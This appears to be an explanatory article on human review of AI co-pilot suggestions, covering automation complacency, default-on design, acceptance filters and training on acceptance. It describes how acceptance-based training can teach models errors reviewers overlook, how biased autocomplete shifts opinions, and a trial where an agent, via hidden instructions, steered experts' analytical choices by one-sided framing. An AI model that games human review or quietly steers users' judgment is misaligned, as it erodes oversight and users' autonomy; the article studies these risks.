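# Human review of AI co-pilot suggestions: default-on design, override rates and automation complacency

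## What an AI co-pilot does and why a person keeps the final say

An AI co-pilot suggests drafts or actions as a person works, and the person makes the final decision. Programmers use co-pilots to write code, doctors to answer patients, and analysts to query data. This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop", meaning that an AI output takes effect only after a person has had the chance to approve, change or reject it. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully the person checks the suggestions. Someone who accepts almost every suggestion may have good reason to trust the system or may have stopped checking, and a log of accepted suggestions looks the same in both cases.

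*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case at a Dutch academic hospital. One language model sorted each message from the hospital's patient portal into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. A second model then drafted a reply using the message, instructions written for that category and selected facts from the patient's chart, such as age, allergies and upcoming appointments. The clinician saw the message and the draft together and chose to start from the draft or from a blank page, but the software did not let anyone send the draft directly.

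One of these messages concerned a stool sample after a norovirus infection. The draft confirmed that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and advised the patient to send the sample after that. The clinician's reply opened with sympathy and advised waiting four weeks. It also mentioned that the sample was for a calprotectin test, which measures a marker of gut inflammation, and explained that a high value might lead to further cultures.

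The system makes a suggestion, and the person reads it and then accepts, edits or rejects it. Edits and rejections can be hard to tell apart. So little of the draft's wording survived in the norovirus reply that it could be called either a heavy edit or a rejection. It is even harder to tell how carefully the person read the draft, because software can record how long it stays on the screen but not whether the clinician checked it against the chart.

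### Four forms of co-pilot

Co-pilots differ in where the proposal appears and in what happens if the person does nothing.

With inline completion, the suggestion appears in the text as the person types. Visual Studio Code's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* describes two kinds for programmers. Dimmed "ghost text" completes the current code at the cursor, and "next edit" suggestions propose a change elsewhere along with its location. The programmer has final control over each fragment and can accept all or part of it with a keystroke, or reject it by continuing to type. GitHub's *Application card* for the feature states that no code changes without deliberate user action and that users are responsible for checking suggestions before accepting them. It also warns that inline suggestions may miss larger design problems, so the programmer has to consider the whole program while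 approving each piece.

A prefilled draft gives the person a complete text to review. At BJC HealthCare and Washington University's medical school, according to WashU IT, a feature of the Epic medical record system drafts replies to patients' messages, and a member of the care team reviews, edits or discards each one before anything is sent. Clinicians at Memorial Hermann (2026), a Texas health system, get drafts of the notes that explain lab and imaging results to patients. The clinician approves the entire text at once by pressing send or sign. A draft the clinician ignores is not sent, but once the clinician decides to use it, every sentence left unchanged goes out as the clinician's own.

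Side-panel advice, such as a risk score, an alert or a suggested diagnosis, appears beside the work and gives the person nothing to send or sign. A doctor who sees it decides whether to order a test and places the order by hand. Formally, this design leaves the person the most control. It also leaves the least evidence of whether the advice influenced the decision, because a doctor who orders a test after seeing a high score might have ordered it anyway.

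The fourth form is the agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself but asks a person to approve some of them first. Each such request is called a permission prompt. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, has several settings for these prompts. In Manual mode it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode it normally makes no edits until the person has approved a written plan, and the person can then still choose to approve each edit. In auto mode a second AI model reviews actions in the person's place and blocks those that go beyond the request or seem to follow from hostile content. Recent versions use auto mode by default for ordinary sessions in a terminal or in the Visual Studio Code editor.

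"Final control" therefore covers quite different powers, and the term fits auto mode poorly. When an action runs without a prompt, no human is in the loop in the sense defined above. The person can still write rules that force a prompt and can switch modes at any time, but this is supervising a process rather than deciding on each proposal. Anthropic warns users in its documentation not to treat auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations.

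A worker may encounter several of these forms in one program. HMH Maestro's *New AI Tools in Epic to Streamline Clinical Workflows* (2026), a notice to clinicians, lists a text assistant that revises their writing and a tool that drafts a summary of a hospital stay from chart data. Epic describes a feature that uses the conversation between clinician and patient to draft the visit note and suggest orders. Errors in the note require a different kind of checking from errors in the orders.

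### Three reasons to keep a person there

The most obvious reason for a person to keep the final say is to catch errors. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations, and GitHub names this as a key reason for human review. Some errors are easy to see. While preparing the Dutch system, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found that it had turned "hearing loss" into "no ears", and they fixed this before launch. A wrong waiting period in a fluent reply is harder to spot, because the reviewer has to know the right one or look it up.

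A person also supplies judgment, which matters because a draft can be accurate and still not be the reply the patient needs. The model in the Dutch hospital worked from the message and part of the chart. The clinician could bring in anything else they knew, such as what the patient tends to worry about, what the test was for, and what would happen next if the value came back high.

A person also keeps the final say because the patient needs someone who can answer for the advice if it turns out badly, and a language model cannot do that. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea of accountability to testing workers. It proposes marking a candidate's finished work in the same way whether the candidate or the AI wrote it, because whoever hands the work over answers for all of it.

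These reasons usually appear together, but a reviewer can meet one without meeting the others. A clinician who sends every draft unread still bears responsibility but catches no errors and adds no judgment, yet the hospital's records show a human approval on every message. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists harms from over-reliance on AI that range from false legal accusations to death.

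### What can go wrong in the reviewer

Over-reliance means accepting wrong suggestions, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* finds under-reliance in clinicians who dismiss alerts or resist adopting a tool. Both terms depend on whether the suggestion was right, so nobody can diagnose either from the person's behaviour alone. Reducing one can also increase the other. A hospital could end over-reliance by telling staff to reject every suggestion, but they would then reject the correct ones too. For that reason, *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* sets the aim as appropriate reliance rather than maximum trust.

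Two further terms describe how a reviewer comes to accept a wrong suggestion. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias is giving the system's output too much weight, even when other available evidence contradicts it. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, but they describe different mistakes. Suppose, for example, that a draft tells a patient that a repeat blood test can wait until the next routine visit, while the latest result in the chart is well outside the normal range. One doctor sends the draft without opening the results because the drafts have been fine for months. This is complacency, because the doctor did not check evidence that was readily available. Another doctor opens the results and sees the abnormal value, but assumes the system took it into account and sends the draft anyway. This is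 automation bias, and further checking would not have prevented the mistake.

The distinction matters for remedies, since a reminder to open the chart might help the first doctor but would not help the second. The two problems are not fully separate, though. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)*, a review of research on both, notes that researchers had typically studied them separately and proposes a single model to explain both.

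Like the other two, a third doctor accepts the draft, in this case after only a glance. This doctor handles only requests for copies of paperwork, and knows from long experience that these drafts are almost never wrong and that a mistake would only mean the patient has to send one more message. Complacency means checking less than the error rate and the stakes warrant. Both are low here, so light checking is reasonable.

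Reviewers' mistakes also differ by what the system did. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as both doctors did with the blood test. An error of omission is failing to notice or act on something because the system did not flag it. If the clinician in the norovirus case had sent the draft unchanged, the patient would not have heard about further cultures. That might not have been an error, but it shows how omissions happen. A reviewer who only proofreads will miss what the draft leaves out, because no sentence in it is wrong.

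Errors of omission are especially easy to make when advice appears in a side panel. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI decision support in medicine, coins the term "AI Omission Trust" for the tendency to treat a missing alert or a low risk score as positive reassurance. An alert can also be missing because the system has failed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* treats errors of both commission and omission as an improper transfer of responsibility from the clinician's judgment to the system. Both therefore conflict directly with the third reason for having a reviewer.

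### Where these ideas come from

The worry is older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants and flight decks where machines ran the process and a human operator stood by for trouble. She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates everything possible and leaves the operator only the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

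Both jobs are harder than they look. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use, so an operator who once ran the plant by hand may be a beginner again by the time something breaks and the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the operators of her time relied on skills they had built up through manual work, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Bainbridge drew on vigilance research to argue that nobody can attend for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." A deeper problem is that the company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because a person whose judgment was not good enough to make a decision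 has no clear basis for judging the result.

To reduce the problem, she suggested that operators could take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators. If they had to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a pace they could follow, even if that made it somewhat less efficient. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

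How far this carries over to co-pilots depends on their form. A doctor reading a draft about a stool sample works at a human pace and often knows more about the patient than the model was given, so checking the draft is possible, if tedious. Checking a risk score computed from hundreds of variables is much closer to the impossible task, and so is checking an agent that works faster than anyone can read. The argument about lost skill seems to apply to every form, since judging a reply or a piece of code draws on the experience of writing many.

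The terms for the two opposite failures come largely from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they commonly traced to false alarms. These are frequent when designers ignore how rare the condition is. If a condition affects one patient in a thousand, an alarm that catches every case but also sounds for one healthy patient in a hundred will sound about eleven times per thousand patients, and about ten of those alarms will be false. A nurse who starts ignoring it is responding sensibly to its record, but will also ignore the true alarm.

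In their scheme, abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without considering how this affects the people around it, so that the human role becomes a by-product. This is close to Bainbridge's complaint, and it puts part of the blame for a careless reviewer on whoever designed the reviewer's job. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report for the US Army, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues treated it as established that operators often both overuse and underuse automated aids.

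Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argued that whether people rely on automation too much or too little depends in large part on trust. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Their examples of too much trust include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their examples of too little trust include paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of automation.

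In their account, trust should match what the system can do, a match they called calibration. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities and leads to misuse, and distrust falls short of them and leads to disuse. They added two finer measures. Resolution is how strongly trust responds to differences in capability. If the drafts get much worse after a software update and the doctor's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the system as a whole. In the Dutch hospital, a clinician with high specificity might rely on the paperwork drafts but check the medication drafts line by line.

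Lee and See also distinguished trust from reliance, which is behaviour. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and self-confidence. A doctor with forty messages waiting may send a draft she distrusts. Another may trust the drafts but type her own two-line reply because it is quicker. An acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that people accept, records what both doctors did but not how far they trusted the system. Judging whether that trust was deserved also requires a separate count of how often the drafts were right.

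## How a suggestion is chosen, shown and accepted

An acceptance rate is a ratio of log entries, and much happens before anything reaches the log. The process is easiest to follow in code editors, because several of their makers have published the details. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) uses the example of a short program with a function that feeds a penguin a fish. The programmer is renaming the function's input from "fish" to "food", and so far she has typed "fo".

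### From keystroke to log entry

Programmers do not have to ask for a suggestion. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied a 2022 version of Copilot that offered one whenever the programmer paused. Cursor, a rival code editor, runs its Tab model each time the user types a character or moves the cursor. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

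For each request, the editor assembles a prompt. Copilot's prompt now contains code the programmer viewed recently, the current file with numbered lines, her recent edits and the line where the cursor is. Because the cursor moves with almost every keystroke, putting its line last lets the server reuse its work on everything before it.

The model can return nothing or one or more edits, each with a file, a line number, the text to delete and the text to add. In the penguin example, it returns four edits. One completes "food" at the cursor, two change later lines in the same file, and the last changes a line in another file that calls the function.

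The editor then displays the edit in one of seven ways, depending on what it changes. Missing letters at the cursor can appear as ghost text, while a rewritten line may appear beside the old one. In one test of the new system, programmers dismissed 1.7% of ghost text suggestions and 5.3% of the others, though the suggestions also differed in content. Another test kept the model the same but made ghost text appear all at once instead of bit by bit. Accepted suggestions per user fell by 10%, partly because users saw fewer suggestions, but the amount of accepted text that survived did not change significantly.

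The programmer presses Tab to accept the edit. The editor has already stored the other edits, so it can show the next one without calling the model again, and she can accept each with another Tab. The editor waits 200 milliseconds before showing a stored edit, because one that appears too quickly can interrupt typing. That is very little time to check the previous edit, though she can take longer before pressing Tab again.

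The software then logs what happened. In 2022, Copilot's log recorded the time of each event, the action, the prompt and the suggestion. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 66,329 log entries from a large technology company. These entries also recorded the code editor's version, how long the suggestion took to generate, how much of it the developer accepted, and any changes the developer made to it before the next request.

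Pressing Tab is easy to log. It is less clear what to write down when the programmer doesn't press it, and different teams have settled this differently:

- In the 2022 Copilot data, typing something else counts as a rejection.
- Microsoft's teams now count a suggestion as dismissed only if the user explicitly dismisses it. If the user neither accepts nor dismisses it, they count it as ignored.
- At JetBrains, another maker of code editors, pressing escape, clicking the mouse or moving the cursor counts as a cancellation. De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, leave ignored suggestions out of the cancellation rate but treat them as negative examples when they train their filters.
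- RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a plugin that reports a rejection if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within 10 seconds.

Under the last rule, if a programmer studies a suggestion for eleven seconds and then accepts it, the data would apparently record a rejection. This is awkward because the system depends on people reading carefully.

These logs don't record what the person was thinking between seeing a suggestion and pressing a key. For *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues had 21 programmers complete a task with Copilot and then label a video of their own session. Checking suggestions took up 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Some of that checking came after acceptance, because programmers sometimes pressed Tab to see the code in colour or to find out where a series of one-line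 suggestions was heading, and planned to check it later. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

### Filters that predict acceptance

Users never see many of the suggestions a co-pilot generates. De Moor and colleagues report that at JetBrains, 31% of generated suggestions are shown and users accept 31% of those, or roughly one in ten of all generated suggestions. A display filter helps decide which suggestions to show, usually by predicting whether the user will accept them.

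GitHub had a filter of this kind by 2022. According to Jackson and colleagues, Parth Thakkar found that Copilot used logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, to turn 11 facts into a score. These included the programming language, the last characters before the cursor and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score fell below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Jackson and colleagues do not know what GitHub trained the formula to predict, but their best guess is whether the user would accept the suggestion.

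Mozannar and colleagues designed a two-stage filter. The first stage uses only the code and the user's recent behaviour. If the user has rejected the last 30 suggestions, for example, the system can skip generating another, which saves computing time. If the first stage is inconclusive, the model generates a suggestion and the second stage scores it.

A test of the design used past data from 535 Microsoft programmers who wrote Python with Copilot over two weeks. At one setting, the filter would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions that Copilot had shown, and users had rejected 94.7% of those. If the filter had hidden suggestions at random, 77.5% of them would have been ones that users rejected. At the same setting, the system would also have avoided generating 12.9% of the suggestions.

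A more aggressive setting would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, of which users had rejected 91.3%. The paper calculates that this would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, but describes the higher figure as a likely overestimate. The paper's own counts give a rate of 38%. Out of every 100 suggestions, the filter would hide about 53, including 4.6 that users would have accepted, leaving 17.9 accepted suggestions among the 47.1 shown.

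Even the corrected figure is a large rise, although the suggestions themselves did not improve. Users would have accepted fewer suggestions in total, but the acceptance rate rose because the filter removed so many that they would have rejected.

Live tests showed a similar pattern. When JetBrains turned on its filters for users of three programming languages, the acceptance rate rose by 33% to 48% relative to users without them. The share of all code that came from suggestions fell by 10% to 14%. The groups were small, with 62 to 151 people each, and the fall was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with the filters also hiding some suggestions that people wanted.

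Fewer interruptions may well be worth that trade-off. Microsoft's teams found that ghost text a user had ignored could reappear moments later in another visual form. When they suppressed these repeats, dismissals per user fell by 22.4%, with no significant change in accepted suggestions.

The information that goes into a filter deserves more suspicion. Jiang and colleagues predicted acceptance with 92% accuracy on a balanced set of accepted and rejected suggestions, and their two most important predictors were the editor's version and the developer's past acceptance ratio. The version may stand in for the quality of the underlying model, since the company said the two were correlated. The past ratio describes the developer, and *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a filter that goes further by using only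 the developer's behaviour.

Suppose one programmer accepts nearly every suggestion because she has stopped checking, while a colleague rejects many because he reads closely. A filter that relies on past acceptance will tend to show more suggestions to her and fewer to him. This correctly predicts what each will do, but it sends more suggestions to the person less likely to catch errors.

Filters also distort the data used to train later filters, since users can't accept or reject a suggestion they never saw. De Moor and colleagues have to switch off the existing filters to collect fair training data, which makes the product noticeably worse for the users involved.

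### When is a suggestion worth showing?

A filter needs a threshold, and a simple calculation can supply one. Showing a suggestion costs the time it takes to read, whether or not the person accepts it. It saves time only if the person accepts. On average, then, a suggestion is worth showing if

P(accept) × time saved > reading time.

The lowest probability of acceptance at which it makes sense to interrupt is the reading time divided by the time an accepted suggestion saves. If reading takes 2 seconds and an accepted suggestion saves 12, that probability is 2/12, or about 17%. A cut-off of 15%, like GitHub's old one, makes sense if an accepted suggestion saves at least 6.7 times as long as it takes to read.

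Mozannar and colleagues derive a fuller version that counts the time the user spends waiting for the suggestion as well as reading it. They define the time saved as the time the user would take to write the code after rejecting the suggestion, minus the time they would take to edit the suggestion after accepting it.

Both versions treat acceptance as good news. But some accepts are mistakes, and a mistake can cost far more than a good suggestion saves. The full rule therefore separates the two kinds of accept. Show the suggestion only if

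P(good accept) × time saved − P(bad accept) × cost of the mistake − reading time > 0.

For example, people might accept one type of suggestion 35% of the time it appears. This is made up of 30% where the suggestion is correct and saves 12 seconds, and 5% where it is wrong and the user later spends 60 seconds finding and fixing the error. Reading the suggestion takes 2 seconds each time. Under the simple rule, the expected saving is 0.35 × 12 = 4.2 seconds, which is more than the reading time, so the system shows the suggestion. The full rule counts savings only from correct suggestions and subtracts the time spent on errors and reading, which gives 3.6 − 3 − 2 = −1.4 seconds. Showing the suggestion loses the user 1.4 seconds on average, so the system should hide it.

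The suggestion would be worth showing if a bad accept wasted less than 32 seconds. If more careful reading let the user catch half of the errors she now misses, bad accepts would fall to 2.5% and the total would rise to +0.1 seconds, but an extra tenth of a second of reading would bring it back to zero.

Mozannar and colleagues' formula can include part of the time lost to mistakes, because a user who notices an error while finishing the task spends longer editing. It leaves out errors found later, such as one that a colleague finds after a month. The researchers could not estimate the times in the formula. Their best model of reading time explained only 13% of the variation, and they judged writing and editing times even harder to estimate. Their filter therefore uses only the probability of acceptance, which stays at 35% in the example however much time the wrongly accepted suggestions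 waste.

### Training on accepts and rejections

Cursor changed the model itself rather than using a filter to hide some of its output. Jackson and colleagues describe using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to raise its score, and basing that score on users' decisions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average score for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. The model therefore scores highest if it shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%.

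The method works only with reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases new versions throughout the day and needs 1.5 to 2 hours to collect the data for each step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with a fifth fewer interruptions. That is an improvement, but neither figure measures the quality of the accepted suggestions.

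GitHub reports a similar pattern for the model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The May 2025 release showed 18.8% fewer suggestions and had a 23.2% higher acceptance rate. The November release cut the number shown by another 24.5% and raised the rate by 26.5%. If GitHub calculates the rate per suggestion shown, the total number accepted stayed level in May and fell by about 4% in November.

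Critics of this kind of training worry that it rewards suggestions for looking right, and the worked example shows how that could happen. With Cursor's simplified scores, the suggestion with a 35% acceptance rate earns 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, so the model learns to show it even though it wastes the user's time. A second suggestion that people accept 28% of the time, and that is never wrong when they do, would save 1.4 seconds on average after reading time but earn only 0.03. Training on acceptance therefore favours the worse suggestion, partly because of the 5% of cases in which users accept it when it is wrong. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of jumps to other parts of the code, but neither would distinguish a good acceptance from a bad one.

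There is decent evidence that acceptance is a flawed target for choosing suggestions, because it can favor short ones over more complete ones. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance and used it to rank fragments of correct solutions to 164 programming problems, from the first word up to the whole answer. When the prompt already contained at least a line of the solution, the top-ranked fragment fell within the first fifth of the answer for over 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was only the first token, a word or part of a word. A short fragment is easier to agree with because it contains less that could be wrong. The researchers caution that their data came only from Copilot, which may have tended to show short suggestions.

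GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for Copilot's suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* concedes that this could favour a large volume of short, simple suggestions. The company began to optimise for other measures too, including how much accepted text stays in the file. An early version of the new training overcorrected, producing long completions padded with comments.

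The number of accepted suggestions can also hold steady while less of the accepted text survives. When Microsoft's teams tested their 2026 model without changing the editor, accepted suggestions per user stayed about level, but the number of accepted characters still there after 30 seconds fell by 13%. Surviving text had also fallen with an earlier version. The teams suspected at the time that people were accepting promising beginnings and later rewriting them, so they trained the 2026 model to write more complete suggestions. Shorter suggestions would also lower the number of surviving characters.

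These results show that training on acceptance favours short suggestions, and that acceptance can hold steady while less of the accepted text stays in the code. None of them shows that this training led to more errors in finished code. The stronger claim, that it teaches a model to produce convincing mistakes, still rests mostly on reasoning about what the reward encourages.

Defenders of the method can reply that rejections carry information about quality. A programmer who wants "food" and sees "fool" will not press Tab, and a model learns a lot about code from millions of such rejections. Mozannar and colleagues' data support this, since people evidently respond to what a suggestion contains. Their predictor ranked a random accepted suggestion above a random rejected one 80% of the time when it had access to the suggestion itself, and 63% of the time when it did not.

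In a smaller set of sessions from 21 programmers, giving the predictor information about what the person was doing at the time, such as writing new code or looking something up, raised its accuracy from 62% to 84%. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. They decided whether to accept an answer mainly by how accurate they believed the AI was, and they carried that belief from one task to the next even though the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. People can therefore accept a suggestion because they had a good experience with the AI on a different task.

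With enough data, much of this noise averages out. Errors that most people miss do not average out, because they push the score in the same direction every time. Suppose that 40 of every 100 suggestions in the worked example are wrong, and that users reject 35 of them and accept 5. As the defenders say, training discourages the 35, and the model may make far fewer mistakes. But training also rewards the 5, so the remaining mistakes will increasingly be the kind that people overlook. The catch rate, the share of wrong suggestions that users override, could then fall even as the model improves, making reviewers less useful as a check on it.

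Better signals would help to the extent that they measure something other than the moment of acceptance. The simplest is whether the programmer keeps the accepted text. Microsoft's teams check after 30 seconds and again after 5 minutes, which should catch many cases where a programmer accepts first and reads afterwards. The checks will miss errors that nobody notices, because the programmer keeps that text too.

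Later corrections could fill some of that gap. A failed test, a reversed change or a bug fix is evidence about the code itself, provided the company can trace the faulty line back to the suggestion. These signals arrive slowly, which is a serious obstacle for a method like Cursor's that needs fresh data every couple of hours. They are also an imperfect measure of quality, because programmers revise good code when requirements change and leave bad code alone if nobody runs it.

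The reward can also leave out the user's decision. *NES* (2025), a framework for suggesting edits, scores a suggestion by how closely it matches a known correct edit. Microsoft's teams use a second AI model to grade suggestions, along with automatic checks such as whether the code still compiles. But they tuned the grader's instructions over 24 rounds to better match a record of which suggestions users had accepted and rejected, so users' judgment still partly influences the reward, including any mistakes they failed to notice.

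## What changes when suggestions are on by default

Copilot shows programmers most of its suggestions without being asked, and the clinicians at the Dutch hospital received drafts they had not asked for. Both tools are default-on, meaning the AI's suggestion appears or takes effect unless the person acts to prevent it. This definition covers three settings, and the person's task is quite different in each.

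A tool that is on by default runs until someone switches it off. One example is Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default in August 2026, according to the newsletter writer mvidmar in *The AI Architect*. Users who want to approve most actions themselves have to choose another mode.

A suggestion can be shown by default, like Copilot's ghost text, or applied by default. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, actions go ahead unless a second AI model or one of the user's own rules stops them.

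The result of doing nothing matters most. Ignoring ghost text rejects it, even if the programmer was only distracted, but in auto mode the action goes ahead unless the programmer stops it.

A clinician who uses a prefilled draft opts in to the whole draft, then has to opt out of any sentence that should not go to the patient.

### Why people keep the default

Most research on defaults concerns choices such as organ donation, pension plans and car insurance. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that preselecting an option shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). By a standard conversion, making an option the default would raise the share of people who choose it from 50% to about 77%. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by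 Default*, a plain-language account of the same analysis, reports a matching gap of 27 percent for two-option choices.

The average effect is a poor guide to any particular case. Most of the studies found a positive effect, but several found no significant effect and two found a negative one. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, point to the analysis's I² of 98%, which means that nearly all the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance. The average cannot predict the effect of a default-on co-pilot, particularly since a co-pilot's draft has to be checked for mistakes and a pension plan does not.

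The explanations for default effects apply to co-pilots better than the measured effect size does. Jachimowicz and colleagues describe three ways a default can work: keeping it saves effort, it can look like a recommendation from whoever set it, and people can treat it as what they already have and judge every alternative as a departure from it. In their analysis, defaults had larger effects when they worked in the second or third way. If that holds for co-pilots, letting users reject a suggestion with one key will not cancel its influence, because it removes only the effort.

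All three routes apply to a prefilled draft. Effort is the most obvious, although it sometimes favors ignoring the draft, as when a doctor types her own two-line reply because that is quicker than editing. The implied recommendation comes from the hospital. A clinician may reasonably assume that the hospital tested the system before showing drafts to staff, and may take the system's presence as a hint about how the hospital wants the inbox handled.

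Default-on suggestions also change the clinician's starting point, which is harder to notice. A clinician writing from scratch has to ask what the patient needs to know. When a draft is already on the screen, it is natural to check it for errors instead, which makes it easy to miss an omission such as the further cultures in the norovirus case.

Time pressure probably makes this worse. White and colleagues ran four experiments, one preregistered with a nationally representative sample, and combined them with four pilot studies. Defaults that favoured the desired behaviour had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly, but little or none when they had more time. The experiments did not test co-pilots, but a doctor with forty messages waiting is much closer to the hurried condition than to the unhurried one.

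### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A suggestion that completes a sentence can also express an opinion. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) tested whether such opinions influence writers. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an AI assistant whose suggestions argued for or against social media. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and significantly more likely to say they held that opinion themselves.

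Saved effort could explain the paragraphs. It cannot by itself explain the survey, where the assistant was no longer offering anything to accept.

The follow-up work is larger and rules out more explanations. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) describes two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contested public questions. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026. Participants' stated attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, and most did not notice the bias. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the shift appeared across topics and among people of all political leanings.

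In these experiments, biased autocomplete changed people's opinions more than a ready-written list of the same arguments did, which suggests that the suggestions did more than tell people about arguments they had not considered. The researchers' explanation is that the writers end up composing the biased view themselves, and earlier psychological research had shown that writing a position can persuade the writer of it. On this account, someone accepts a phrase to save typing and is then partly persuaded by having written the paragraph.

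The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci found this surprising because both methods have given people some protection against misinformation in other research, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. The result is a problem for anyone relying on a notice that the AI may be biased, which is among the cheapest safeguards a company can add.

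The experiments show that unrequested suggestions can change what people think as well as what they write. They don't show how long the new opinions last, since the surveys followed the writing task. The researchers also built in the bias deliberately.

### Anthropic's trial on expert judgment

The people in those experiments were members of the public writing about politics. Professionals doing the work they trained for might be harder to move, and Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial that put this to the test. The full account is by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

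*现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a study in which fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, each analysed a dataset with Claude Code. All had passed a knowledge test, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined. The board wanted to know whether to extend or end the service. It would extend the service if it raised farm productivity by roughly 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity.

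The analysts therefore had four choices to make before they could give an answer:

- They could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost.
- They could compare how farms changed after joining with how other farms changed over the same period, or compare the two groups' levels directly and adjust for their differences.
- They could estimate the effect on the farms that had joined or on the whole membership.
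- They could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

A competent analyst could defend either option in each case, but each choice could change the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold.

For each participant, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour in each choice, and a fifth flip decided which it would favour in the final recommendation. The researchers put these leanings in hidden instructions, where they also told the agent to stay honest, not alter the data, and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flips.

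On the four analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agent had made no difference, the figure would have been 50%. An option was about 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival (86% versus 14%).

The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. Recommendations differed by 17 points depending on the agent's leaning (p = 0.069). If the leaning had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cut-off. With only 50 people, the trial is too small to either establish or rule out a real effect of that size.

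The four earlier choices limited the analysts' control over the final recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could weigh the final question independently and still reach the answer that the coin flips had made likely, because the earlier choices had already settled what the estimate measured.

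The agent did this without deceiving anyone, mostly by making the case for one option and leaving out the other. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, adds that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its side before the participant had taken a position. In 39% of decisions the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. This looks like another case of the shifted starting point, except that many participants may have had no view of their own to shift.

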